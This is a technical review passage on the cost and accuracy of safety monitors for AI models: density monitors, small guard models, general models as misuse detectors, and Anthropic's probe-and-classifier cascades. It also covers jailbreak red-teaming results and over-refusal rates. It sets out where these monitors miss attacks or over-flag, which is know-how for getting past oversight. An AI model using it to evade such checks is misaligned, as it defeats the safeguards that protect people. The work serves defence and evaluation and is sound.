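The ranking of the methods by memory use depends on the network. A classifier small enough to run on a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory might have 64 activations and ten classes. For that classifier, boxes would take 5 KB, the Mahalanobis summary 19 KB, and a 1% sample from 50,000 training images 128 KB. The hash counters, which are the smallest monitor for ResNet-50, would still take 3.3 MB because their size doesn't depend on the number of activations or classes.

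Evidence from real embedded hardware is limited. Luo and Shrivastava cite phones and smart sensors as a reason to save memory. Ravikumar and colleagues also had small devices in mind, but took their measurements from operation counts and a graphics processor. Cheng and colleagues applied their monitor to a system that detects the car in front on a motorway, but reported no detection figures for that application. Little published work from 2025 or 2026 measures density monitors on microcontrollers. Research on the underlying methods has continued. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, concerns the stored reference data.

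There is also little recent work on density scores over language model activations, and memory is one possible reason. A language model produces a new set of activations for every token. With 4,096 activations per token at 2 bytes each, a single layer produces about 8 MB for a text of 1,000 tokens, so storing a million normal texts in full would take 8 terabytes. A mean and covariance matrix for that layer would take only 67 MB, but ordinary conversations cover so many subjects that a single Gaussian may describe them badly. A simple probe on the same layer needs only about 4,096 weights, or 16 KB.

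### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In most of these tests, a monitor succeeds if it flags an unfamiliar image, but the user cares whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers have treated detecting unfamiliar images as a substitute for detecting wrong answers, and that a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one.

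A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that flagged all the brightened images as unfamiliar would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images also, by design, accepts familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

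To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which used the true labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They ran it on 27 collections of unfamiliar images, with two networks each, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, the median share was below 93%, even though the detector would get a perfect score on the usual benchmark. The share was lower still for images with altered brightness or blur, and for images that an attacker had manipulated to fool the classifier.

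The gap can be much wider in use, because these tests contain a large share of unfamiliar images. Sun and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 75.1% of normal ImageNet test images. If 1% of the images in use came from new classes, the model would be wrong on about 25.7% of all images. Unfamiliar images would account for only 1 percentage point of that, so a perfect detector of them would catch about 4% of the errors.

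The 1% sample caught as many unfamiliar images as the full data did, but Sun and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers either version caught, so compression may still make the monitor worse at catching errors. The same monitor may not be best for both tasks. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out for detecting unfamiliar images.

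The classifier was wrong on 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Building the box monitor without them raised its average recall for errors from 75% to 77%, left precision unchanged at 68%, and used no extra memory.

Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom also wrote this paper, repeat the objection in their survey but don't dismiss unfamiliar inputs. They recommend testing whether a monitor catches errors under each kind of threat identified as likely in a safety analysis. One example is a pedestrian detector trained in summer that later has to detect people in winter clothes.

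Density monitors need no examples of the failure, which answers part of the objection. Luo and Shrivastava note that labelled anomalies are often unavailable or rare, and that a classifier trained on them needs new labels whenever the data change. A count-based monitor can keep up with such changes by adding new normal records to its counters and subtracting old ones. Guérin and colleagues accept the same constraint, testing only monitors that use nothing beyond the classifier's own training data. They mainly criticise how researchers evaluate such monitors.

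Ravikumar and colleagues tested a monitor that learns from examples of unfamiliar images. They gave their classifier one additional class for such images and trained it on two collections of them. The check added almost no computation or memory. Across nine tests, its average AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.991 for the Mahalanobis method, which needed four times the computation of the classifier. However, six of the nine tests used the same collections as the training. In the three tests with a collection that was new to the classifier, the average was 0.874 for the learned class and 0.993 for the Mahalanobis method. Checking only the highest class probability, which needs no training on unfamiliar images, averaged 0.866.

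Density monitors can still depend partly on examples of failures. Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier on validation data to set the weight of each layer, though they report similar performance when they tuned the method on normal data alone. Developers also usually have examples of one common failure, because any labelled test set contains familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. A learned anomaly score for those errors could be as small as one weight per activation, about 8 KB for ResNet-50, so it would add almost nothing to the memory and computation needed to run a density monitor for failures without collected examples.

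## Small guard models that run as separate programs

A guard model is a complete language model that has to process the text of each prompt and answer from the beginning, whereas a density monitor or a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. But a guard needs no access to the monitored model's internals, so a company can use the same guard with any chatbot, including one available only through an API.

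### Weights, reading and cache

The memory for a guard's weights is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8 to get bytes. A guard with 4 billion parameters takes 8 GB at 16 bits, 4 GB at 8 bits and 2 GB at 4 bits. The guard takes up this memory even when nobody is using the service.

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the same guard needs about 8 trillion operations for an exchange of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of these operations go to processing the exchange, because the verdict is usually only the word "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category code. A guard that checks the prompt first, and later the prompt together with the answer, processes the prompt twice unless it keeps the intermediate results from the first check.

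The guard needs its own KV cache because it computes different values from the monitored model and can't reuse that model's cache. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard from Meta, stores 16,384 numbers for each token, or 33 KB at 16 bits per number. Checking an 8,000-token conversation therefore takes about 260 MB of cache, and a server running 100 such checks at once needs 26 GB, roughly ten times the memory used by the weights. Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't shrink the cache.

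### Training a small guard on a larger one's labels

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher has to process each training text only once, so the compute it uses doesn't grow with the traffic the student later handles.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as a teacher. It labelled about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours on a graphics processor with 8 GB of memory. They then tested the teacher and students on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, many chosen because they look harmful. The labels for this test did not come from the teacher.

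The teacher had a recall of 73.6% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. A student with 0.5 billion parameters, a sixteenth of the teacher's size, had a recall of 70.8% and a false-positive rate of 3.8%. The student wrongly flagged 23 prompts and the teacher 29, a difference too small to show a real improvement. The student was also somewhat worse at naming the right category of harm on plainly worded prompts.

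Even smaller students lost more accuracy. DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters that can classify text but not generate it, caught 77.1% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 10.3% of harmless ones. A network with about 4 million parameters took under half a millisecond per prompt on a desktop processor. In one training run, it caught 49% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless ones, both worse than the teacher's results.

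A student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. Llama Guard often failed to flag personal information, and it marked some prompts as safe even though they came from collections of only harmful requests. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected such labels before training, but the corrections did not clearly change the scores in a test on their smallest network.

The delivery company DoorDash used the same approach on its own traffic. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the company first screened messages between customers and couriers with a free moderation service, then a fast language model, then a more precise one. After several months it had about 10 million data points, which it used to train an internal model. That model now handles 99.8% of messages, most of them in under 300 milliseconds, and passes the rest to the more precise language model, which can take up to three seconds.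 DoorDash has not published the internal model's recall. The free service had cleared about 90% of messages without a second check, so if those messages were in the training data, the internal model may have learned to miss whatever the free service missed.

### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Developers can also shrink a guard by pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute little, or by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Meta's original guard, introduced in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), had 7 billion parameters and so needed 14 GB at 16 bits. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta combined pruning and quantisation with distillation to make a version of about 440 MB that runs on a phone.

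The developers of one small guard model started from a general language model with 16 layers. They ran training text through it, compared each layer's input with its output, and removed the four layers that changed their input least, because such layers contribute little. In each remaining layer, they measured how strongly each of the 8,192 units responded on average and kept the 6,400 with the strongest responses.

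They then stored most weights in 4 bits each, which allows only 16 values. Each group of 256 weights has a scale s, equal to the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.5. They rounded every weight to a whole multiple of s between −8s and 7s. If the largest absolute value is 0.15, s is 0.02, and a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04. The team continued training with this rounding so the network could adjust to it.

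The last step works only because a guard model needs few output tokens. A general language model scores about 128,000 possible next tokens, but Llama Guard's verdicts use only 20. Removing the others from the output layer cut it from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 without affecting the verdicts.

| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original model at 16 bits | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of 16 layers and about a fifth of the units in the others | 2.1 GB |
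| Store the weights of the main layers in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input vocabulary table in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Delete the unused outputs | 0.4 GB |

The original model's 2.8 GB includes one large table twice, because the phone software could not share it between the model's input and output. On other hardware, the original would take about 2.4 GB.

The researchers trained the compressed model to match the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which raised its F1 score by 1.3 points over ordinary training. On Meta's internal English test, the results were:

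| Model | Size | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4, with a prompt only | Not public | 0.805 | 15.2% |

On English text, compressing the 1B model caused no measurable loss in performance. Most of the loss came from using a 1B model instead of an 8B one, which doubled the false-positive rate. If half of the test cases were unsafe, the F1 scores would correspond to a recall of about 92% for the 8B model and 89% for the compressed 1B model.

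The results in other languages were worse. The compressed model's false-positive rate was no lower than the uncompressed 1B model's in any of the eight tested, and in French it rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. The compressed model also wrongly flagged about two to four times as many safe texts as the 8B model in each of these languages. Fedorov and colleagues recommend the 8B model where developers have the resources to run it.

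Average scores can also hide which decisions changed. In tests on small image classifiers, *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found that storing weights in fewer bits changed decisions mostly on inputs already close to the boundary between two classes. For a guard, those would be inputs scoring near the threshold.

On a Motorola Razr phone, the compressed guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, which is a long wait before every message. However, the test used only the phone's main processor, not its AI hardware.

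Meta tested the guard on the kinds of harm it had been trained to recognise. Results on other tests can be much lower. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compared the uncompressed 1B guard's verdicts with human labels on 86 answers to harmful requests. The guard caught 55.6% of the harmful answers, and only half of its flags were correct.

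### Newer small guards

Developers choosing a guard of this size in late 2026 have better options. The 0.6-billion-parameter model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) had the second-highest average F1 on prompts in its comparison, behind the 8-billion-parameter version. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter guard that came within 1.7 points of the best average on prompts, with up to 16.6 times lower latency than guards built on ordinary language models. The guard's unquantised 16-bit weights would take about 0.6 GB, close to the size of Meta's compressed model.

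*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that reducing the guard from 4 billion parameters to 0.8 billion lowered its average F1 on seven sets of prompts only from 92.1 to 90.9. Answers were harder to judge than prompts. On one benchmark that labels both, F1 was 95.9 for prompts and 71.9 for answers, mainly because the guard missed harmful answers to adversarial prompts. A high score on prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guard of the same size will check answers well.

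Distillation can also shorten the text that a guard has to process. *MobileGrail* (2026) trains guards of 1.6 to 2 billion parameters to check the actions of AI agents that operate phone apps. The teacher model's prompt contains detailed rules and worked examples for each app. The student model learns to give the same verdicts from a much shorter prompt, so it doesn't have to process the rules again at every step.

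### A narrow task at Airbnb

Airbnb's classifier for pricing and payment violations enforces one policy, for which many examples are available. Gibson and Elmalaha fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of these examples. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902 on a separate test set of 10,000 examples, weighted for the evaluation. Its P99 latency was about 85 milliseconds, within Airbnb's limit of 200.

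GPT-6.1 Sol, with a prompt of about 400 words, had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.88. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples raised the large commercial models' scores by one to three points, to about the level of the fine-tuned model, but also raised their cost by 20 to 40%. The longer prompt helped only modestly for models fast enough to meet the limit.

The large models also returned a verdict without a score, so Airbnb could not raise the threshold to reduce false positives, which stop legitimate content from being published. It could only rewrite the prompt and test the result.

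Airbnb says its model costs about 1% as much as the large commercial models, but the ratio depends on traffic. The company pays a fixed price for a graphics processor and would pay a commercial provider for each call. The two cost the same at roughly 15 to 30 calls a minute, and below 15 the commercial models would be cheaper. They would cost 10 to 20 times as much at 300 calls a minute, and 100 to 200 times as much at 3,000, which one processor can probably handle. These figures use list prices and cover only the cost of serving the model.

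Some companies now sell decision models, which fall between these two options. A decision model is fast because it generates no text, and it returns a probability, so the customer can set a threshold. Of the models Airbnb tested without fine-tuning, TypeSafe's Jev was the most accurate under 100 milliseconds, but it cost nearly five times as much as Airbnb's own processor. Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Customers have to choose the threshold themselves, and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026) warns that many people leave it at 0.5 without checking whether that suits their task.

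### The case for general models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) is much less favourable to specialised guards. The title refers to an older idea in AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. In early 2025 the researchers had five products sold or released as safeguards and six general models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classify the same prompts as harmful or benign. The test had 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get past a model's safeguards.

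All six general models scored higher overall than any of the five products. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, worked by prompting an older general model, GPT-3.5. LLM Guard caught almost none of the harmful requests when they were written plainly, but it flagged many of the same requests inside a jailbreak.

Scope partly explains this last result, because LLM Guard and one other product were built to detect jailbreaks and similar attacks, not harmful subjects. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, is a fairer comparison. The researchers tested it only on direct harmful prompts, where its recall averaged about 63% across 11 categories, compared with 85% for GPT-4. But it caught 46.7% of harmful requests for expert advice, while none of the general models caught more than 30%. Each category has only about 30 prompts, and the difference may reflect policy more than ability, since someone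 has to decide when a request for medical or legal advice counts as harmful.

Commenters on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers' post about the study, objected mainly to the cost. One wrote that developers already know more compute improves detection, but that having a model check its own traffic is not worth doubling a service's compute. The researchers had argued that large models were relatively inexpensive, and the commenter replied that the total cost matters, not the price of a query. The researchers answered that a smaller model from the same family might add only about 10%, but they had not tested this.

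The same commenter doubted the measured false-positive rates because general models tend to flag requests over far-fetched harms, and the study's benign prompts may have been too obviously harmless to trigger this. GPT-4's false-positive rate, which was 1.5% on those prompts, could therefore be higher on real traffic.

### Whether small guards fail on varied tasks

Small guards may do well on narrow, stable tasks and badly on varied or unfamiliar ones, which would reconcile the results. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, partly supports this explanation. It measured detection, false positives, latency and cost for 33 systems.

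Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of ordinary harmful prompts with no false positives, in 0.19 seconds. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with 0.3% false positives, in 0.72 seconds. The difference in detection was not statistically significant. Small guards did about as well on harmful answers, and at the median they were about five times as fast as general models.

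Cost depended heavily on how the researchers ran the models. Qwen3Guard cost $0.129 per 1,000 prompts when it handled them one at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b through an API, but only $0.004 when it processed many together. Airbnb's break-even point reflects the same effect, because a company that rents a processor also pays for the time it is idle.

The general models did better on jailbreaks. On harmless requests that the researchers had put into a jailbreak format, the specialised detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general models. The general models also caught more attacks on three of the four datasets.

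However, this is weak evidence that small guards fail because of variety. Qwen3Guard handled 11 categories of harm, which is not a narrow task. The researchers also ran most specialised systems only on the task they were built for, so the detectors that did badly on jailbreaks were mostly different products from the guards that did well on ordinary prompts. The high false-positive rates also depend on how one labels a harmless request in a jailbreak format. A commenter on the earlier study argued that ordinary users don't write jailbreaks, so blocking them all does little damage. The researchers replied that some people use such formats for fiction.

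General models also failed on some unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers drew harmful words as pictures made of characters, the median general model caught 10.1% of them. Specialised detectors caught 43.1%, but the two that did best also flagged most harmless pictures. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, the detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models had instructions to look for harm, not injections, so a better prompt might narrow this gap.

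Training seems to explain more of the differences than size does. The F1 of Airbnb's model rose by 0.34 after fine-tuning, while its size stayed at 2 billion effective parameters. Another commenter on the 2025 study reported that general models given a few examples in the prompt beat specialised guards of about the same size, even after adjusting for false positives. A developer can also train a guard to apply whatever policy it receives instead of a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two such guards, which are large by the standards of this section at 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking at applying several written policies at once, but they were right on every policy for only 43.6% and 46.3% of texts.

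Small guards are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. All ten guards tested in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) were less accurate on newly written prompts than on public benchmarks, some slightly and others much less so. A developer can retrain a guard on the new cases, but this may take many examples; Airbnb needed hundreds of thousands for one policy. For rules that change from week to week, Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large model with a good prompt.

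## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and their cost from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic runs blocking monitors called Constitutional Classifiers on its Claude models to stop them from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used separate guard models that added about a quarter to the compute Claude needed. A version from January 2026 adds about 1%. Much of the reduction came from putting a probe in front of the guard model.

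Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. It expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so an attack that works only briefly is less dangerous.

### Two guard models in 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two guard models trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models used the list to generate example prompts and answers, along with translated, paraphrased and adversarial versions, and the researchers fine-tuned the guards on the results. One guard reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it, using caching to update its score efficiently at every token, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

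An early prototype used classifiers as large as the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with strict thresholds. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a real product.

The next version used guards based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and covered only chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without guards. It increased compute by 23.7%. On 5,000 random conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

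Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% figure by applying a cost per input token and per output token to a sample of traffic, assuming efficient software. When they trained guards of five sizes on the same data, the smaller ones consistently caught fewer attacks at the same false-positive rate.

### Four versions and their relative cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four systems. The table gives each system's compute as a percentage of the first system's.

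| System | What runs | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | A prompt classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5, and a smaller classifier for the answer | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One Haiku 3.5 classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier on all traffic, then one based on Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 |
| Production grade | A probe on all traffic, then a Haiku 4.5 classifier whose score the system averages with the probe's | 3.5 |

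The last-generation system judged each answer without the prompt, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own. The exchange classifier fixes this by reading the prompt and answer together. It needs 50% more compute because it now checks answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one.

These percentages are relative to the old monitor, not to Claude. If the last-generation system still added 23.7% to Claude's compute, the newest one would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4. But Opus models use more compute than the Sonnet model in the 2025 estimate, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to them. The figures of 23.7% and 1% are therefore not directly comparable, and the drop from 100% to 3.5% is a better measure of how much less compute the monitor itself uses.

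### Why the small first stage took most of the compute

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77% of it, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Running the second stage on everything would take only 2.3 times as much compute as a cascade with these settings.

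The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, so the newer base model and more efficient software must have contributed about as much as the cascade did. According to the paper, the updated second-stage classifier reduced compute threefold. Combined with the cascade's 2.3-fold saving, that would give a 6.9-fold reduction, which is higher than 5.4, perhaps because the simple formula leaves out some compute.

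In the table's units, the first stage used about 21.4 of the total compute of 27.8, and the second used about 6.4. Eliminating the second stage's compute would have reduced the total by only 23%. Replacing the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, reduces the total to about 6.4. The production system also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the second stage's compute to 6.4 × 0.55 = 3.5, matching the reported figure. The probe therefore reduced total compute by a factor of about 4.3, and the lower escalation rate reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8.

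### How the probe scores a text

For each token, Claude's layers each produce a vector of activations. The probe joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector ψ_t, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here t is the token's position, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The result z_t is a logit, a score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts it to a probability of harm, with 0 corresponding to 50%. The server can compute the sum one layer at a time, so it doesn't need to store the long vector.

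A single token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the researchers replaced each score with the average of the last 16. The probe then flags text as harmful only when scores stay high over several tokens.

Training the probe is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would label that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's score there towards 50%.

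Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's score is high. If z̄_t is the averaged score, the weight of position t in the training loss is

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The researchers set τ, which controls how strongly high scores dominate, to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has 80 positions with a score of −3, followed by 20 with a score of +2. The first 80 together get only 2.6% of the weight, so the probe can score the harmless beginning as harmless with little penalty.

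The same formula penalises false alarms heavily. If a harmless exchange has 99 positions at −3 and one at +2, that one position gets 60% of the weight. This suits a monitor that checks an answer as it appears, because one false alarm stops the answer.

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average:

e_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·e_(t−1)

Each new average depends only on the new score and the previous average, so the server stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. This saves only about 60 bytes per conversation at 4 bytes a number, and the researchers describe the benefit as convenience. An α of about 0.12 would give the same average lag as a 16-token window. After a sudden change in the score, the average would then take six tokens to move halfway to the new score.

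A 2025 study by some of the same researchers, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), had already tested a running average, scoring each prompt by the highest value the average reached. The probe did about as well as a separate guard that needs 2% as much compute as the main model. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt instead made the probe worse than the smallest guard tested, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. Google DeepMind had a similar problem with its probes for Gemini.

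### Checking the operation counts

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how little computation a probe needs. They describe the 27-billion-parameter model as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard based on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 8 billion operations per token.

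The layer and width figures are wrong for this model. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. The figure of 46 layers belongs to the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, according to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). In Ji's printout of the model's structure, 4,096 is the size of an intermediate vector inside each layer. With the correct figures, the probe takes about 667,000 operations per token.

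The figure of 8 billion operations per token is roughly right, though a little high. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion parameters for the smaller model's main layers and 0.7 billion for its vocabulary table. A classifier that outputs a single score uses the vocabulary table mainly to look up its input, so it needs about 6.4 billion operations per token.

After both corrections, the guard needs about 10,000 times as many operations as the probe, rather than the 21,000 times that the paper's figures imply. The probe's compute is still negligible, and its 333,000 weights take only about 0.7 MB of memory at 16 bits each, compared with about 8 GB for the guard.

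### What made the probe accurate

Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of Claude. The training data included no exchanges from these people. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers did worse. Reading fewer layers would also save almost no computation.

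The probe failed most often when it was trained with neither the 16-token average nor the weighted loss. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Averaging over much shorter or longer windows gave worse results. The probe also did better with the weighted loss than with the method Sharma and colleagues had used to train their answer classifier. That method gradually shifts training towards the highest score so far, and once the shift is complete, the probe learns from only one position in each exchange.

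The probe beat the small first-stage classifier from the two-stage cascade and almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, even at thresholds that gave equal refusal rates on general conversations.

The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of their data, labeled by a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. More data did not improve the probe. A probe has only one weight per activation, so it may have learned all it could from the smaller set.

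### Averaging the probe and the classifier

When the probe escalates an exchange, the production system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

In the researchers' tests, this kind of average let fewer attacks through than either monitor alone. It also did better than an average of two separate classifiers, even though a second classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

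Averaging helps when two monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor's score contains random error with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of the two then has a standard deviation of

σ · √((1 + ρ)/2)

With ρ = 1, the two always make the same mistakes, so averaging has no effect. With ρ = 0.5, averaging shrinks the error by 13%.

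A small reduction in error can matter a lot at a strict threshold. Suppose harmful exchanges score 4σ higher than harmless ones on average, the errors follow a bell curve, and the operator allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%. One monitor alone would catch about 82% of harmful exchanges. The average of two would catch about 94% if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, but only 84% if ρ is 0.9.

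Cunningham and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked the same red-team exchanges. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' rankings matched each other. One plausible reason is that the probe uses the activations of the model under attack, while both classifiers are separate models that process only the text. The researchers chose the best weights for averaging each pair's scores on the same data they used for testing, which overstates how well the averages perform. The overstatement is probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.

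The average applies only to escalated exchanges, so the probe's misses still limit the recall of the whole system. On the test data, a cascade of this kind let through fewer attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute, which implies an escalation rate of about 1%. The production system escalates 5.5% of exchanges, which uses more compute but tolerates more probe errors.

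### Refusals on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without blocking any. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the traffic it received. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false-positive rate on harmless queries is at most slightly above 0.05% and probably below it.

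The overhead figures measure compute but not delay. The probe can produce its score while Claude is writing, but the separate classifier needs at least one additional pass. If the system pauses the answer during this check, the pause will delay 5.5% of exchanges, which is enough to raise P99 latency.

How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. In its announcement, Anthropic compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of 87%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals per conversation, measured on a sample of 5,000, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

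The 2026 paper also gives refusal rates on production traffic for its own versions of the earlier systems. The last generation refused 0.073% of queries, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the two-stage cascade 0.036%. The production system refuses 0.05%, about a third less than the last generation but about 40% more than the two-stage cascade. Since the systems ran on different models in different periods, some of this gap may come from differences in traffic.

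The abstract of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR conference site describes the two-stage cascade, which has a 0.036% refusal rate, as the production-grade system and the probes as a further exploration. The full paper instead describes the probe-based version as production-grade.

Changing a classifier's rules can also improve its accuracy. After launching Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. It now flags far fewer harmless biology requests.

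### Evidence on robustness

Anthropic tested each system by paying outside red-teamers, who deliberately try to defeat safeguards, to find universal jailbreaks. The researchers counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the counts, assuming that failures are rare and independent.

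| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest failure rate, but it failed only once, which is too few failures to establish the ranking. If it were only as robust as the last-generation system, there would be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of the two systems' 14 combined failures, given its share of their queries. The same calculation for the two-stage cascade gives a chance of about 50%.

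The results more firmly support a weaker claim, that the savings caused no measurable loss of robustness. The production system's failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8 times that of the last generation, so a large deterioration is unlikely. The comparison with the two-stage cascade is much less precise, and the data are consistent with a failure rate five times the cascade's.

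The evidence for reading the prompt and answer together is somewhat better. The three systems that do this had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If all four systems were equally robust, the previous generation would have had 13 or more of the 21 failures about 4.5% of the time.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because red-teamers build on attacks that have already worked, so failures tend to cluster. For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave red-teamers practice questions with the scoring criteria. These changes probably made each query more effective, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

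The paper also reports that the production system's first serious failure took 30 hours to find, the longest time among the four systems. This is weak evidence because the production system had only one such failure, while a system with 13 had more chances for one to be found early.

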